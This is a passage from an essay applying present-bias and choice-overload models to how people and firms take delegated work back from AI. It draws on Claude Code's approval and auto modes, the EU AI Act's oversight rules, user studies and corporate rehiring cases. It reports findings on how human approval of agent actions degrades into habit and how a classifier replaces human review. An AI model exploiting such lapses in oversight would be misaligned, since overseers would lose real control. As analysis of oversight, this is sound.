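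The studies of 401(k) menus could not make any of these comparisons because they used administrative records, which show the number of funds but not employees' plans or how long each choice would have taken. The gamble and arithmetic experiments come closest to the comparison in the last row, and their results favour overload, or at least some effect of long menus that does not depend on delay. But their participants were choosing gambles or sums, not deciding whether to save for retirement.

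#### Employees who meant to save more

The best evidence that people procrastinate over retirement saving comes from a survey that did not involve the number of funds offered. *Contributions to Defined Contribution Pension Plans* (Choi, 2015), a review of the research, describes the survey, which Choi and colleagues published in 2002. Some employees said they were saving too little and planned to raise their 401(k) contributions in the next few months. Four months later, only 14 percent of them had done so.

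Choi regards this as consistent with naivety about present bias, but other explanations are possible. People may say in a survey that they intend to save more because it seems the right answer, or they may forget, or change their minds after an unexpected bill. A long menu is an unlikely reason for the delay, because anyone already in a plan could raise their contribution without choosing funds again. The survey result Choi reports shows only that a gap between plans and actions exists in the same setting. It cannot show that extra funds make people put off saving, because it does not compare short menus with long ones.

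Another finding in the review makes lack of money a less convincing explanation. Employees over 59½ can often withdraw their 401(k) savings without a penalty, so they could pay in enough to receive the full match and then immediately withdraw their own money. In a sample of seven firms, 36 percent of the employees who could have done this missed part or all of the match. Some had never joined the plan, and others contributed too little. The number of funds can hardly have stopped those already in the plan from contributing more. Inattention could explain their behaviour as well as procrastination could.

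#### Late joiners and well-paid employees

If people who fail to join are procrastinating, many of them should join eventually, when they have an unusually quiet week or their present bias is weaker. Employees do join late. In Vanguard's voluntary plans in 2025, 39 percent of people with less than two years in the job were saving, compared with 80 percent of those with ten years or more. That gap may partly reflect more frequent job changes among people who do not save. But at one company that Choi describes, employees joined gradually over the four years after they were hired. At another firm, many new employees joined sooner because a rule made them decide within thirty days.

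Iyengar and Kamenica state in a footnote that the number of funds affects participation only by changing how fast people join. If so, long menus would delay saving without preventing it, which would fit the procrastination account. They credit this finding to the 2004 chapter, but the chapter reports no analysis of how fast people joined. Even a real delay would not show that procrastination was the cause, because an overloaded employee might also return to the form years later, for instance after a colleague recommended a fund.

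The model's oddest prediction is that higher stakes can make people less likely to act, and comparing employees by pay might test it. In voluntary 401(k) plans in 2025, 16 percent of employees earning under $15,000 took part, compared with 89 percent of those earning over $150,000. If higher stakes were the main reason employees stayed out of these plans, one might expect the well paid to join less often than the low paid.

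That does not refute the prediction, since someone on $15,000 may have nothing to spare, and in the model very high stakes can end the delay. A better test would be whether extra funds discourage well-paid employees from joining more than they discourage others. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues do not report that comparison. Iyengar and Kamenica found that long menus steered savers away from shares, and that this effect did not differ by income or wealth.

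#### How the two could work together

The overload and procrastination explanations are compatible. Joining a 401(k) plan costs no money, and Choi suspects that the main obstacles are the paperwork and the mental effort of choosing. A long menu could therefore make the decision harder, as the overload explanation holds, and present bias could then lead people to put off a few hours of hard thinking for years. Simplified enrolment forms raise participation, but they reduce both thinking and paperwork, so their success is consistent with either explanation or both.

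The fund data fit O'Donoghue and Rabin's model only if longer menus led employees to plan a more laborious choice, which nobody measured. The data fit choice overload without that assumption. An employer that shortened its list would not need to know which explanation was right, but an employer that wanted to add a single better fund would need to know. Adding that fund could harm procrastinators if choosing it took hours of work, but it might help overloaded employees if it was so clearly better that they could stop comparing the rest.

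## The options people have for taking work back from AI, and how they use them

People who hand work to AI also have several options for taking it back, but these differ from one another far more than retirement funds do. Some take a single key press, while others take months of hiring. They also serve two purposes that people often confuse: stepping into a task while the AI is doing it, and narrowing or ending a standing delegation so that the AI does less of the work in future, or none.

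The manager of the reporting team could stop the agent one Friday, correct a wrong date and let it finish. This would take her a minute, but somebody has to be watching the agent to step in. The following Friday, the agent would write the report as usual. To take the task back for good, she would need about ten hours and a colleague who can write the report.

### What software and the law provide

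Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and changes software, gives users several ways to take work back. They can interrupt it while it works. In manual mode, it asks them before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews those actions instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, pressing Shift+Tab once switches a running session from auto mode to manual, but the next session starts in auto mode again unless the user also changes a setting. Users can write rules that block particular actions in every mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

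Undoing the agent's work is almost as quick, but less complete. Claude Code saves the files before each instruction, and a user can go back to any of the last hundred saved points in a session. Anthropic warns that this does not reverse changes the agent makes through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, or most changes made by the helper agents it starts. It also can't recall an email the agent has sent. By default, the program deletes the saved files about 30 days after the session's last save.

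The European Union's AI Act will require some of these powers for high-risk systems, including many that employers, schools and lenders use to make decisions about people. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

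The powers in Article 14 apply to one decision or one run of the system. The article does not mention ending a standing delegation, or keeping staff who could do the work without the AI. An employer could decline to use the system every time, but only if someone else can do the job.

The rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A shop's refund decisions would probably not count as high-risk.

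### What each option takes and what it brings

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of effort. The times for the slower ones are rough estimates for a small firm, and a bank or carmaker could need far longer.

| Option | Effort now | What it brings later |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the AI | Seconds | A correction to one task; the AI does the next one as before |
| Undo its changes | Seconds, if the software saved the earlier state | The old files; no change to future tasks |
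| Require approval again | A key press or one setting | A person decides on each action, and spends time on each |
| Narrow its permissions | Minutes to a few hours | The AI can no longer take certain actions |
| Do the task oneself | The full length of the task, every time | Control and practice, for as long as the person keeps it up |
| Give it to other staff | Hours or days of handover, then their time | People do the task from then on |
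| Change supplier | Weeks of comparing, negotiating and moving data | Perhaps better quality or terms |
| Hire somebody | Weeks or months, then a salary | People do the task, and may be able to take back others |
| Rebuild the process | Months | A division of work that the organisation has chosen deliberately |

Changing supplier often takes no work back from AI. If the shop moved its refund claims from one AI company to another, it would end one standing delegation and begin a new one. People would decide the claims again only if the new supplier employed people to do so.

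Most of these options also take effort after the first day, whereas in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2001 model a person makes an effort once and benefits forever. If the shop receives 150 claims a week and a colleague spends two minutes on each, the final check takes the colleague five hours a week. The model can allow for this by subtracting the weekly effort from the weekly benefit. But a manager who thinks only of the hour it takes to arrange the check will overrate it.

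### Stepping in while the AI works

People use the quickest options. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked them to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

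Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but they may not be watching it more closely overall. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, from approving every action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Few interruptions of AI agents seem to come from people who want to do the work themselves. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort half a million interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In about one in seven, the user was taking over, either because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves.

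Claude Code also hands decisions back by stopping to ask questions, so users can take back a decision without having to remember to. On complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason, in 35 percent of cases, was to let the user choose between approaches.

None of this measures how often people end a delegation. Anyone who gave up Claude Code altogether would drop out of the data, so the experienced users may be the people it suited. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and don't measure how many people stopped approving actions and later started again. And a person starts most Claude Code sessions, whereas the agent that writes a status report every Friday does so without anyone's help.

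#### Getting approvals back

Since that study, Anthropic has changed the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most paid individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and interactive sessions on every plan now usually start that way. In February, users approved each action by default, but now the classifier does so unless they ask to do it themselves.

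The program makes it slightly easier to give up approvals than to get them back. When it asks for permission to run a command in manual mode, the user can say yes and switch to auto mode in the same answer. She has to respond anyway, so widening the agent's role takes no extra step. To return to manual mode, she usually has to think of it herself, although the program goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

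Getting approvals back may also achieve less than people expect. Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action, though most of those actions were probably harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent refused a clearly dangerous command that had replaced an ordinary one. About 17 percent refused it early in a session, compared with 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its new default. The programmer Simon Willison, who questions other parts of Anthropic's case, agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe.

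Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them for a whole piece of work, and were much more demanding about these than about small requests. The refund manager's option A, taking back the final check, looks more like the stream of small requests. If his colleague has 150 claims a week to approve and nearly all are in order, she may soon approve them out of habit and have the final decision in name only.

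### What people want to hand over

Most people seem to want to give AI part of a task rather than all or none of it, so they have a use for the options in between. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would give to a system that could do all of it. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People chose to give the entire task in 15 percent of the 2,601 answers and none of it in 16 percent.

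Their answers depended on the kind of task. For communication, 25 percent chose to hand the entire task to AI, compared with 11 percent for tasks at work. For mental health and emotional support, 32 percent wanted AI to do nothing. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task than people who had not, even after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust in AI and other differences. This does not suggest that experience makes people want work back, though people who had a bad experience may be less likely to try AI for the same task again.

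Participants also described in their own words how the AI should work. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for this kind of limited freedom. Yet only 9 percent of the written answers explicitly kept the power to review, approve or override, while 66 percent asked for some kind of help or collaboration. Many people apparently picture working alongside the AI without thinking about how they would stop it. The tasks were hypothetical, and nobody had to say what they would do if they changed their minds.

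People can also regret delegating work that the AI did well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students said the riskiest part was that the agent didn't ask for confirmation, although the task was to draft and send the email and most thought its content adequate. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for this task and less than 3 for each of the others.

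Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The students regretted a single act, and none ruled out using the agent in future, but nine would have limited it to low-risk personal tasks. Fifteen asked for better previews of what it was about to do. In the table's terms, they wanted to require approval and narrow permissions, which both take little effort.

Pochampally and colleagues recommend separate permissions for different kinds of action, such as sending emails and searching files. They also warn, without having tested it, that if the system becomes too complex, people may stop engaging with it and choose settings that allow too much or too little. None of these studies, including Anthropic's, varied the number of options people had for taking work back, so they cannot show whether having more options makes people slower to take it back.

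### Firms that took work back

Most reported cases of taking back ongoing work from AI come from firms that replaced staff with it and then wanted people again. Bussewitz (2026) notes in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company … wants you back* that these reversals are nicknamed the "AI boomerang", but that it is hard to know how common they are.

One of the quickest reversals took about a month. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to handle calls. The bank had abandoned the cuts by 21 August, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The Finance Sector Union had taken it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union describes rising call volumes, managers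 offering overtime, and team leaders answering phones.

The bank told Information Age that its assessment of the 45 jobs had been wrong, and it let the staff choose whether to stay. They had not yet left, so the bank did not have to recruit or train anyone. Its statement covered the jobs but not the voice bot, which may have kept answering calls.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, began hiring people for customer service again about a year after saying that its chatbot did the work of 700 people. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, blamed too much attention to cost for "lower quality" and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. But Klarna had only two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson said the company was still "AI-first". According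 to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna hoped that such freelancers would eventually replace a few thousand human agents at outside firms. Much of the work planned for the freelancers had therefore never gone to AI.

Ford returned work to people gradually. In June 2026, the company said that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control did worse than expected. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that these appointments took place over about three years and that many of the engineers were former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president quoted in Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026), said Ford had mistakenly thought that AI and the company's existing design requirements would be enough. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality, so it added people without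 removing the AI.

Ivanova reports that McDonald's went further, ending its use of AI order-taking at drive-throughs after trying it for three years. The system had tried to add bacon to an ice cream order and given another customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets.

A company can rehire people without taking work back from AI. Information Age reports that IBM replaced much of its human resources division with AI and then rehired staff. But Illingworth reports that IBM's AI agent answers 94 percent of human resources queries, even as the company triples its graduate hiring.

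In each of these cases, something made the problem hard to ignore, such as a legal dispute, poor service or absurd orders. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has said that lower warranty and recall costs are now saving the company hundreds of millions of dollars. The manager of the reporting team has less pressure to act, because the agent's reports are accurate and nobody outside the team has complained.

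The cases show how long firms left work with AI, but not when their managers first wanted it back. A firm that took work back after three years may have procrastinated if it noticed the problem in the first month, but not if it noticed only a month before acting. News reports are also more likely to cover reversals than plans that nobody carried out, so the managers who most resemble the one in the refund example are the least likely to appear in them.

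### Regret and rehiring

Surveys might correct for this by including firms that never made the news, but so far they are hard to interpret. In a survey that the talent assessment company SHL published in October 2026, 19 percent of American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the online survey sampled 1,029 employed Americans and 1,007 employed Britons.

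If 19 percent of all employed Americans had been through this, that would be about thirty million people, but Bussewitz describes AI-related job cuts as affecting tens of thousands. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, applies the percentage only to workers whom AI had replaced, a far smaller group. The two accounts cannot both be right, and the survey is a poor guide to how often firms take work back.

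The survey is more useful for showing what people want before they will return. Among those whose employers had asked them back, 51 percent wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8 percent would not return on any terms. The Commonwealth Bank avoided most of these difficulties by reversing its decision before its staff had left. Doing so after they have left may take a firm more money and time.

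The research firm Forrester found that 55 percent of employers say they regret cutting jobs for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Forrester expects them to reverse half of those layoffs, with some of the new jobs going abroad or paying less. In some studies covered by TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*, about a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Illingworth reports that 32 percent of American managers have already rehired for a role they cut because of AI.

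The 32 percent who rehired and the 55 percent who have regrets come from different groups of people, so the difference between the two figures is not the share who procrastinated. An employer can also regret a decision without thinking it worth reversing. Some may keep a disappointing system because they fear competitors. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, 64 percent said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value.

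To find out how many firms fail to carry out their plans, researchers would have to ask managers which tasks they intend to take back from AI and by when, then ask again after that date. Andre and colleagues did this with consumers' subscriptions. The surveys of employers covered only regret and past rehiring.

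## Whether the procrastination argument holds for AI

Until researchers follow managers' plans to take work back from AI, the best available test is to split the procrastination argument into its premises and compare each with what researchers know about delay elsewhere. For an added option to keep a person from taking work back, all of the following must be true:

1. Taking the work back requires effort now and brings its benefits later.
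2. The person who decides is present biased enough to put it off.
3. She underrates her own present bias.
4. The added option is better in the long run but brings little benefit per week for the effort it takes.
5. Nothing forces her to decide by a certain date.
6. The delay is a mistake by her own standards.

If only the claim about the added option is false, she may still delay, but having too many options is not the reason.

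### Effort now, benefit later

Ending a standing delegation usually takes effort now and brings the benefit later. The manager of the reporting team, for example, would spend ten hours and then gain an hour a week. Interrupting an AI mid-task usually takes seconds and prevents a mistake straight away, so present bias shouldn't lead people to put it off. Anthropic's count of interruptions by Claude Code users is therefore weak evidence of how readily people end delegations.

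The effort and the relief must also fall on the person who decides. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, stress that present bias concerns when people feel a burden or a pleasure, not when money changes hands. A manager who hires a new colleague hardly feels the salary, which comes out of the firm's budget, but does feel the effort of interviewing and training. In a large firm with a recruitment department and a team that redesigns processes, the manager may do almost none of this work and so have little to put off. The benefits may also go to others. If only customers gain from having a person check refunds, the head of customer service may neglect their interests without procrastinating in the model's sense.

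The effort may grow as people's skills fade. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on automated outputs undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. But AI can also make the change easier. Suppose the reporting agent cut the manager's ten hours to three by writing out its own procedure, listing its data sources and drafting the message to the department head. With her β of 0.8, waiting a week would then save her 0.6 hours of felt effort but lose her 0.8 hours of benefit, so she would act at once. However, if she expected the agent to be better at this next month, she would have a new reason to wait.

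### How strong present bias is

Many experiments on present bias let people choose between money sooner and money later. These are a poor guide to choices about effort, because someone who is not short of cash can take whichever payment is worth more and spend it when she likes. Experiments with tedious work are closer to the choices a manager faces.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from experiments that all used the same method, in which participants divide money or work between an earlier and a later date. Researchers vary the dates and the rate of exchange to estimate β and δ together. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. Only nine studies used effort, and researchers may have been more likely to report results that showed present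 bias. Two corrections for this gave a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93, while a third gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies with a wider range of methods and found stronger bias. It estimates β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for everything else (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). It also reports that people are more present biased about effort than about money, but less than about rewards such as food and drink, so the β for effort probably lies between the two estimates.

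One careful experiment produced an estimate in that range. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 people over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83.

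For a fully naive person, β determines how much weekly benefit per hour of work (v/c) a job must bring for her to do it at once. The inverse of this threshold is the longest a job's benefits can take to make up for its effort before she starts putting it off. The table uses δ = 0.99 per week, as in the refund example.

| β | Where the figure comes from | Threshold for v/c | Longest payback before she delays |
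|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | The refund manager | 0.44 | 2.3 weeks |
| 0.75 | Cheung and colleagues, all rewards except money | 0.35 | 2.9 weeks |
| 0.83 | Augenblick and Rabin, unpleasant tasks | 0.22 | 4.6 weeks |
| 0.90 | Imai and colleagues, effort | 0.12 | 8.2 weeks |
| 0.95 | Imai and colleagues, all rewards | 0.06 | 15.8 weeks |

Taking back the whole refund job (option B) requires sixty hours, which the manager would recover in six weeks. The reporting team's change requires ten hours, which the team would recover in ten weeks. A naive person with a β of 0.83 would put off both. With a β of 0.90, he would take back the refunds at once but put off the report, and with 0.95 he would do both. The published estimates therefore don't settle whether he would delay in either example. They do show that the refund manager's β of 0.7 implies a stronger present bias than most estimates for effort,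 and that hardly any plausible β leads to endless delay when the time spent is recovered within a week or two.

The table's δ is also questionable. As O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, caring 1 percent less about each following week means valuing each year at only 0.59 of the year before, which is far more impatient than people are. A weekly δ of 0.999 would be more realistic, but it would barely change the thresholds, from 0.44 to 0.43 at a β of 0.7 and from 0.063 to 0.054 at a β of 0.95.

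#### How long "now" lasts

The length of the present matters more. The table is based on a whole week counting as now, but Imai and colleagues mention an experiment in which a delay of a few hours substantially weakened present bias. If the refund manager decides afresh every working day, a day's delay loses him only two hours of benefit. If he had to do all sixty hours at once, he would then put them off even with a β of 0.95. But sixty hours don't fit into a day. If he worked eight hours at a time, only today's eight would count in full, and he would put them off only if his β were below 0.8.

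A short "now" therefore makes people more likely to delay work that must be done all at once and less likely to delay work they can do bit by bit. O'Donoghue and Rabin list how long a period should be as an open question. They warn that a researcher who treats thirty daily decisions as one monthly decision will greatly overestimate people's impatience.

#### Differences between people and tasks

Average estimates also hide large differences between people and between tasks. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students to complete tasks at home before a final deadline. They classed about 30 percent of the students as probably present biased. For these students, they estimated a β of 0.23 when there was only one task, or 0.62 when they counted attempts instead of completed tasks. When students had several similar tasks, the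 estimated present bias disappeared. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repetition prompts people to set time aside and make definite plans.

If that is right, a manager who takes the same work back from AI in ten shops may be better at getting it done than one who has only one delegation to end. Ending a delegation is usually a single task, so the single-task estimates are the closer comparison.

Tiredness, too, can look like present bias. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks, even on future dates, if they had just finished some. The manager of the reporting team gets her reminder on Friday, after a week's work, which may be the worst time to ask her for ten more hours.

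### Whether people see the delay coming

A person who knows her own present bias cannot postpone forever, so the argument depends heavily on people being naive about theirs. The experiments with unpleasant work support that assumption. Augenblick and Rabin compared participants' predictions with their later choices and estimated that participants understood at most 24 percent of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 and that much insight would expect a β of about 0.96. If her δ is 0.99, she is certain to procrastinate on any single job whose v/c is between about 0.012 and 0.174. Option B, at 0.167, is just inside that range, and the reporting team's change, at 0.1, is well inside it.

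People seem to judge others more accurately than themselves. *Asymmetric Naïveté* describes an online experiment in which participants had an average β of 0.82 but predicted 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves. The reporting manager's colleagues may therefore know that she will not get round to it next Friday, while she is sure that she will.

The best evidence on the other side is *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026), in which a newspaper offered more than a million readers a subscription that either renewed automatically or ended by itself. Automatic renewal reduced sign-ups by 35 percent and left the newspaper with 23 percent fewer subscribers in total over 20 months. Miller and colleagues conclude that most readers foresaw they would be slow to cancel.

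A subscription that renews itself resembles a standing delegation more closely than a transcription task does, so this result matters a good deal. But the inertia the readers expected could come from forgetting as well as from present bias. They also protected themselves by never signing up, which a manager whose agent has been writing reports for half a year can no longer do. The readers who did accept automatic renewal may have been more naive. And an offer of automatic renewal states what will happen if people do nothing, whereas someone who sets up an AI agent may never consider how the arrangement will end.

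There is little evidence about predictions that involve AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI for simple tasks more often than others predicted, and overestimated the time and effort it saved them. Overestimating the savings is a mistake about the AI's usefulness, and it has a different effect from naivety. A manager who overestimates how much the agent saves her will want the work back less than she should, and she may leave it with the agent without ever planning to take it back.

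#### Whether failure teaches them

The reporting manager breaks the same promise every Friday, so she has many chances to learn. O'Donoghue and Rabin say it is central to their analysis that people like her do not learn fully, or that they recognise their general weakness but still underestimate it in each new case.

In *Learning about One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) tested how well people learn from such failures. Over three weeks, 187 participants had two dates on which they could complete up to 40 screens of a dull task, such as counting zeroes. Some days before each date, they stated how likely they were to complete at least half of the screens. At the start, they put the chance for the second date at 61.4 percent on average. After the first date, they lowered it to 53.7 percent, still above the actual figure of 43.6 percent.

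Participants' forecasts were still too high, but only because they had started so far off. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann calculated how much a perfectly logical person with the same initial beliefs would have revised their forecasts, and found no significant difference from how much participants revised theirs. Participants learned just as well when the second date brought a different task. Their forecasts improved eight times as much as they had expected.

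This is a serious objection to the claim that people would delay endlessly. After fifty missed Fridays, someone who learned at that rate would no longer expect to act on the next one. But people in the experiment had a clear record of one recent failure and few excuses for it. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that naivety may survive elsewhere because people blame their failures on something else, or remember them badly after longer gaps.

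*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models people who blame their failures on something other than their own impatience. A person in the model remembers what she did but not why, and she never doubts her flattering view of her own patience, so she explains her failures by changing other beliefs. For example, a smoker who keeps smoking more than he planned may decide that cigarettes help him concentrate. In a stable situation, he eventually predicts his smoking correctly, but he is wrong about what he will do when something changes, such as when a stressful period at work ends.

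The same could happen to the reporting manager. After a few months, she might stop telling herself that she will make the change next Friday and accept, correctly, that she won't make it before the current project ends, while still wrongly expecting to act after that. Or she might decide that the agent's reports are more useful than she used to think, and that reading the figures never mattered much. Her procrastination would then have become a preference for leaving the work with AI, and she would count as satisfied in a survey.

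The model is recent, and the evidence for it is indirect. Heidhues and colleagues argue that it fits the behaviour of experienced payday-loan borrowers better than the assumption that they know themselves accurately. They also show that the error can cancel itself out when people are deciding when to work. Someone who explains her delays by believing she is usually very busy may see an ordinary day as unusually free and get on with the job.

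### A better option that pays slowly

Many of the ways to take work back from AI are too quick to cause the procrastination in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2001 model. Returning Claude Code to manual approval takes a key press. If a person thinks approving actions is worth even a few minutes of her time a week, the benefit exceeds the effort almost immediately, and the model would not predict delay under any estimate of β. She may still not think of switching, but that is a failure of attention. Adding ten more such switches to a product would not create this kind of procrastination, though it might cause choice overload.

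A thorough rebuild of the process is more likely to cause procrastination. It should give the best result, but it takes months. However, a fully naive person puts off a stage only if that stage alone takes more than βv/(1−β), so the total effort is a poor guide to whether people will put off the rebuild. Suppose that rebuilding the refund process would be worth six hours a week to the head of customer service, twice as much as the final check (option A). With a β of 0.83, he would put off any week that required more than about 29 hours of his own time. With a β of 0.9, the limit is 54 hours, and he would probably complete the whole rebuild. A long project with light weeks is therefore less likely to be put off than a shorter one with a single very demanding week, such as the week in which all the staff switch to the new procedure.

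The menu model also assumes that a person can complete only one option, but with AI, people can usually require approvals today and redesign the process later. This assumption is the argument's weakest point, because when people can do both, having more options will often lead them to require approvals without ever redesigning the process, which is better than leaving everything to the AI.

In some cases, choosing one option rules out the others. A department may get only one budget request a year, or hiring a contractor for twelve months may leave no money for a redesign. More often, a manager may think that improving a process is wasted effort when she is about to replace it. If the small change takes a few hours and she believes the replacement is a week away, her reasoning is sound, and her only mistake is misjudging when the replacement will be ready.

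### Dates that force a decision

Even when work stays with AI for years, something may still happen to end the delay. The most obvious example is a failure, as at the Commonwealth Bank and McDonald's. A failure makes each further week without the change more unpleasant. The reporting manager, with her β of 0.8, would act at once if she lost 2.5 hours a week by waiting instead of one. One embarrassing mistake by the AI in front of the department head might be enough to make her act. If the AI makes no such mistakes, she has no such prompt to act, so the delay should last longest where the AI works well and people want the task back for another reason, such as keeping their own judgement in practice.

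A supplier's price rise works the same way if the manager bears the extra cost, but if a central software budget covers it, she has no more reason to act than before.

Audits set a deadline, but people may act only in the last few days before it. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone whose net benefit from doing a task varies at random from one period to the next, without any trend. They prove that her chance of doing it rises as a deadline approaches, whatever her β. People facing a yearly audit could therefore do nothing for most of the year. The auditor also has to ask the right question, because one who checks only whether the status reports are accurate will pass the agent.

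A contract renewal helps against procrastination if the contract lapses unless somebody signs it. The reporting manager would then lose a great deal by missing the date, so she would probably decide by then whether to take the work back. If the contract renews automatically, or if she can cancel in any month, deciding next month is still just as good as deciding now.

She could also set herself a deadline, but in the situation that Heidhues and Strack study, no present-biased person wants an earlier deadline, even if she knows her own bias, because it would remove chances to do the job in an easy week. Many of Bisin and Hyndman's students, however, chose binding deadlines, though these did not raise the number of tasks they completed. Heidhues and Strack conclude that students who do this either do not fit the standard formula or expect their circumstances to change.

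### When waiting is sensible

Even a long delay may not be a mistake. Suppose the reporting manager has no present bias. The change takes her ten hours in an ordinary week but only four in a quiet one, and one week in five is quiet. If she waits for a quiet week, she loses five weeks of benefit on average, worth five hours, and then spends four hours making the change. That total of nine hours is less than the ten she would spend in an ordinary week, so waiting is the better choice. About one time in ten, no quiet week comes for ten weeks, and an observer would see a manager who keeps saying she will do it soon but does nothing.

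The prospect of better AI can also justify waiting. The manager's change takes ten weeks to make up for the effort of making it. If the problem were errors in the reports, and she had good reason to expect a version without them within two months, she would be right to wait. But she wants the report back because nobody on the team looks closely at the figures, and a more accurate agent would give them even less reason to look. There is also always a better version coming. Someone who waited sensibly for the last release, still has the original problem, and starts waiting for the next one begins to resemble the smoker who will quit after the stressful period.

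Heidhues and Strack show how hard it is to tell from a person's behavior whether they are present-biased. They imagine a researcher with unlimited data, who knows the exact chance that a person completes a task in each period before a deadline. If that chance never falls from one period to the next, some pattern of varying costs could produce it for any value of β, including 1, which means no present bias. In one of their examples, someone with a β of 0.7 and someone with a β of 1 behave almost identically in every period.

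Extra assumptions can make matters worse. In another example, the person has no present bias, and the researcher knows her δ and the average and spread of her costs but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The researcher then estimates a β between 0.56 and 0.82, and the false model fits the data so well that the error would be hard to notice. This problem also weakens Bisin and Hyndman's estimates, which depend on an assumed pattern in how busy the students were. The experiments in which people divide work between dates do not have this particular problem.

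A log that showed only when firms ended their AI delegations therefore couldn't show whether they had procrastinated. Heidhues and Strack suggest repeatedly asking people how much they would pay to have someone else finish the job immediately and without any trouble. A person who is waiting for an easy day has fewer chances left as the deadline approaches, so waiting quickly becomes less valuable to her, and her answers change faster than a present-biased person's. In their example, five rounds of answers reveal almost nothing about β, but twenty are enough to determine it. The method needs an approaching deadline, so it might work for an AI contract that is about to end, but not for an agent that runs until someone stops it.

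For an open-ended delegation, researchers could ask managers what they are waiting for. A manager with a good reason to wait can name an event, such as a new colleague's arrival in March, and she acts when it happens. If Heidhues and colleagues are right, people may learn to predict their own stable routines while misunderstanding the cause, so correct forecasts do not prove self-knowledge. Researchers would learn more by asking managers what they would do if something changed, for instance if the job became half as long, and then making that change for some of them.

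### Whether an organisation can procrastinate

The model describes one person, but a committee or a board often decides what work AI does. Groups can act as if present biased even when none of their members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, explain this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose the option that gives them the greater combined well-being. Neither is present biased, but Constantine's daily discount factor δ is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8.

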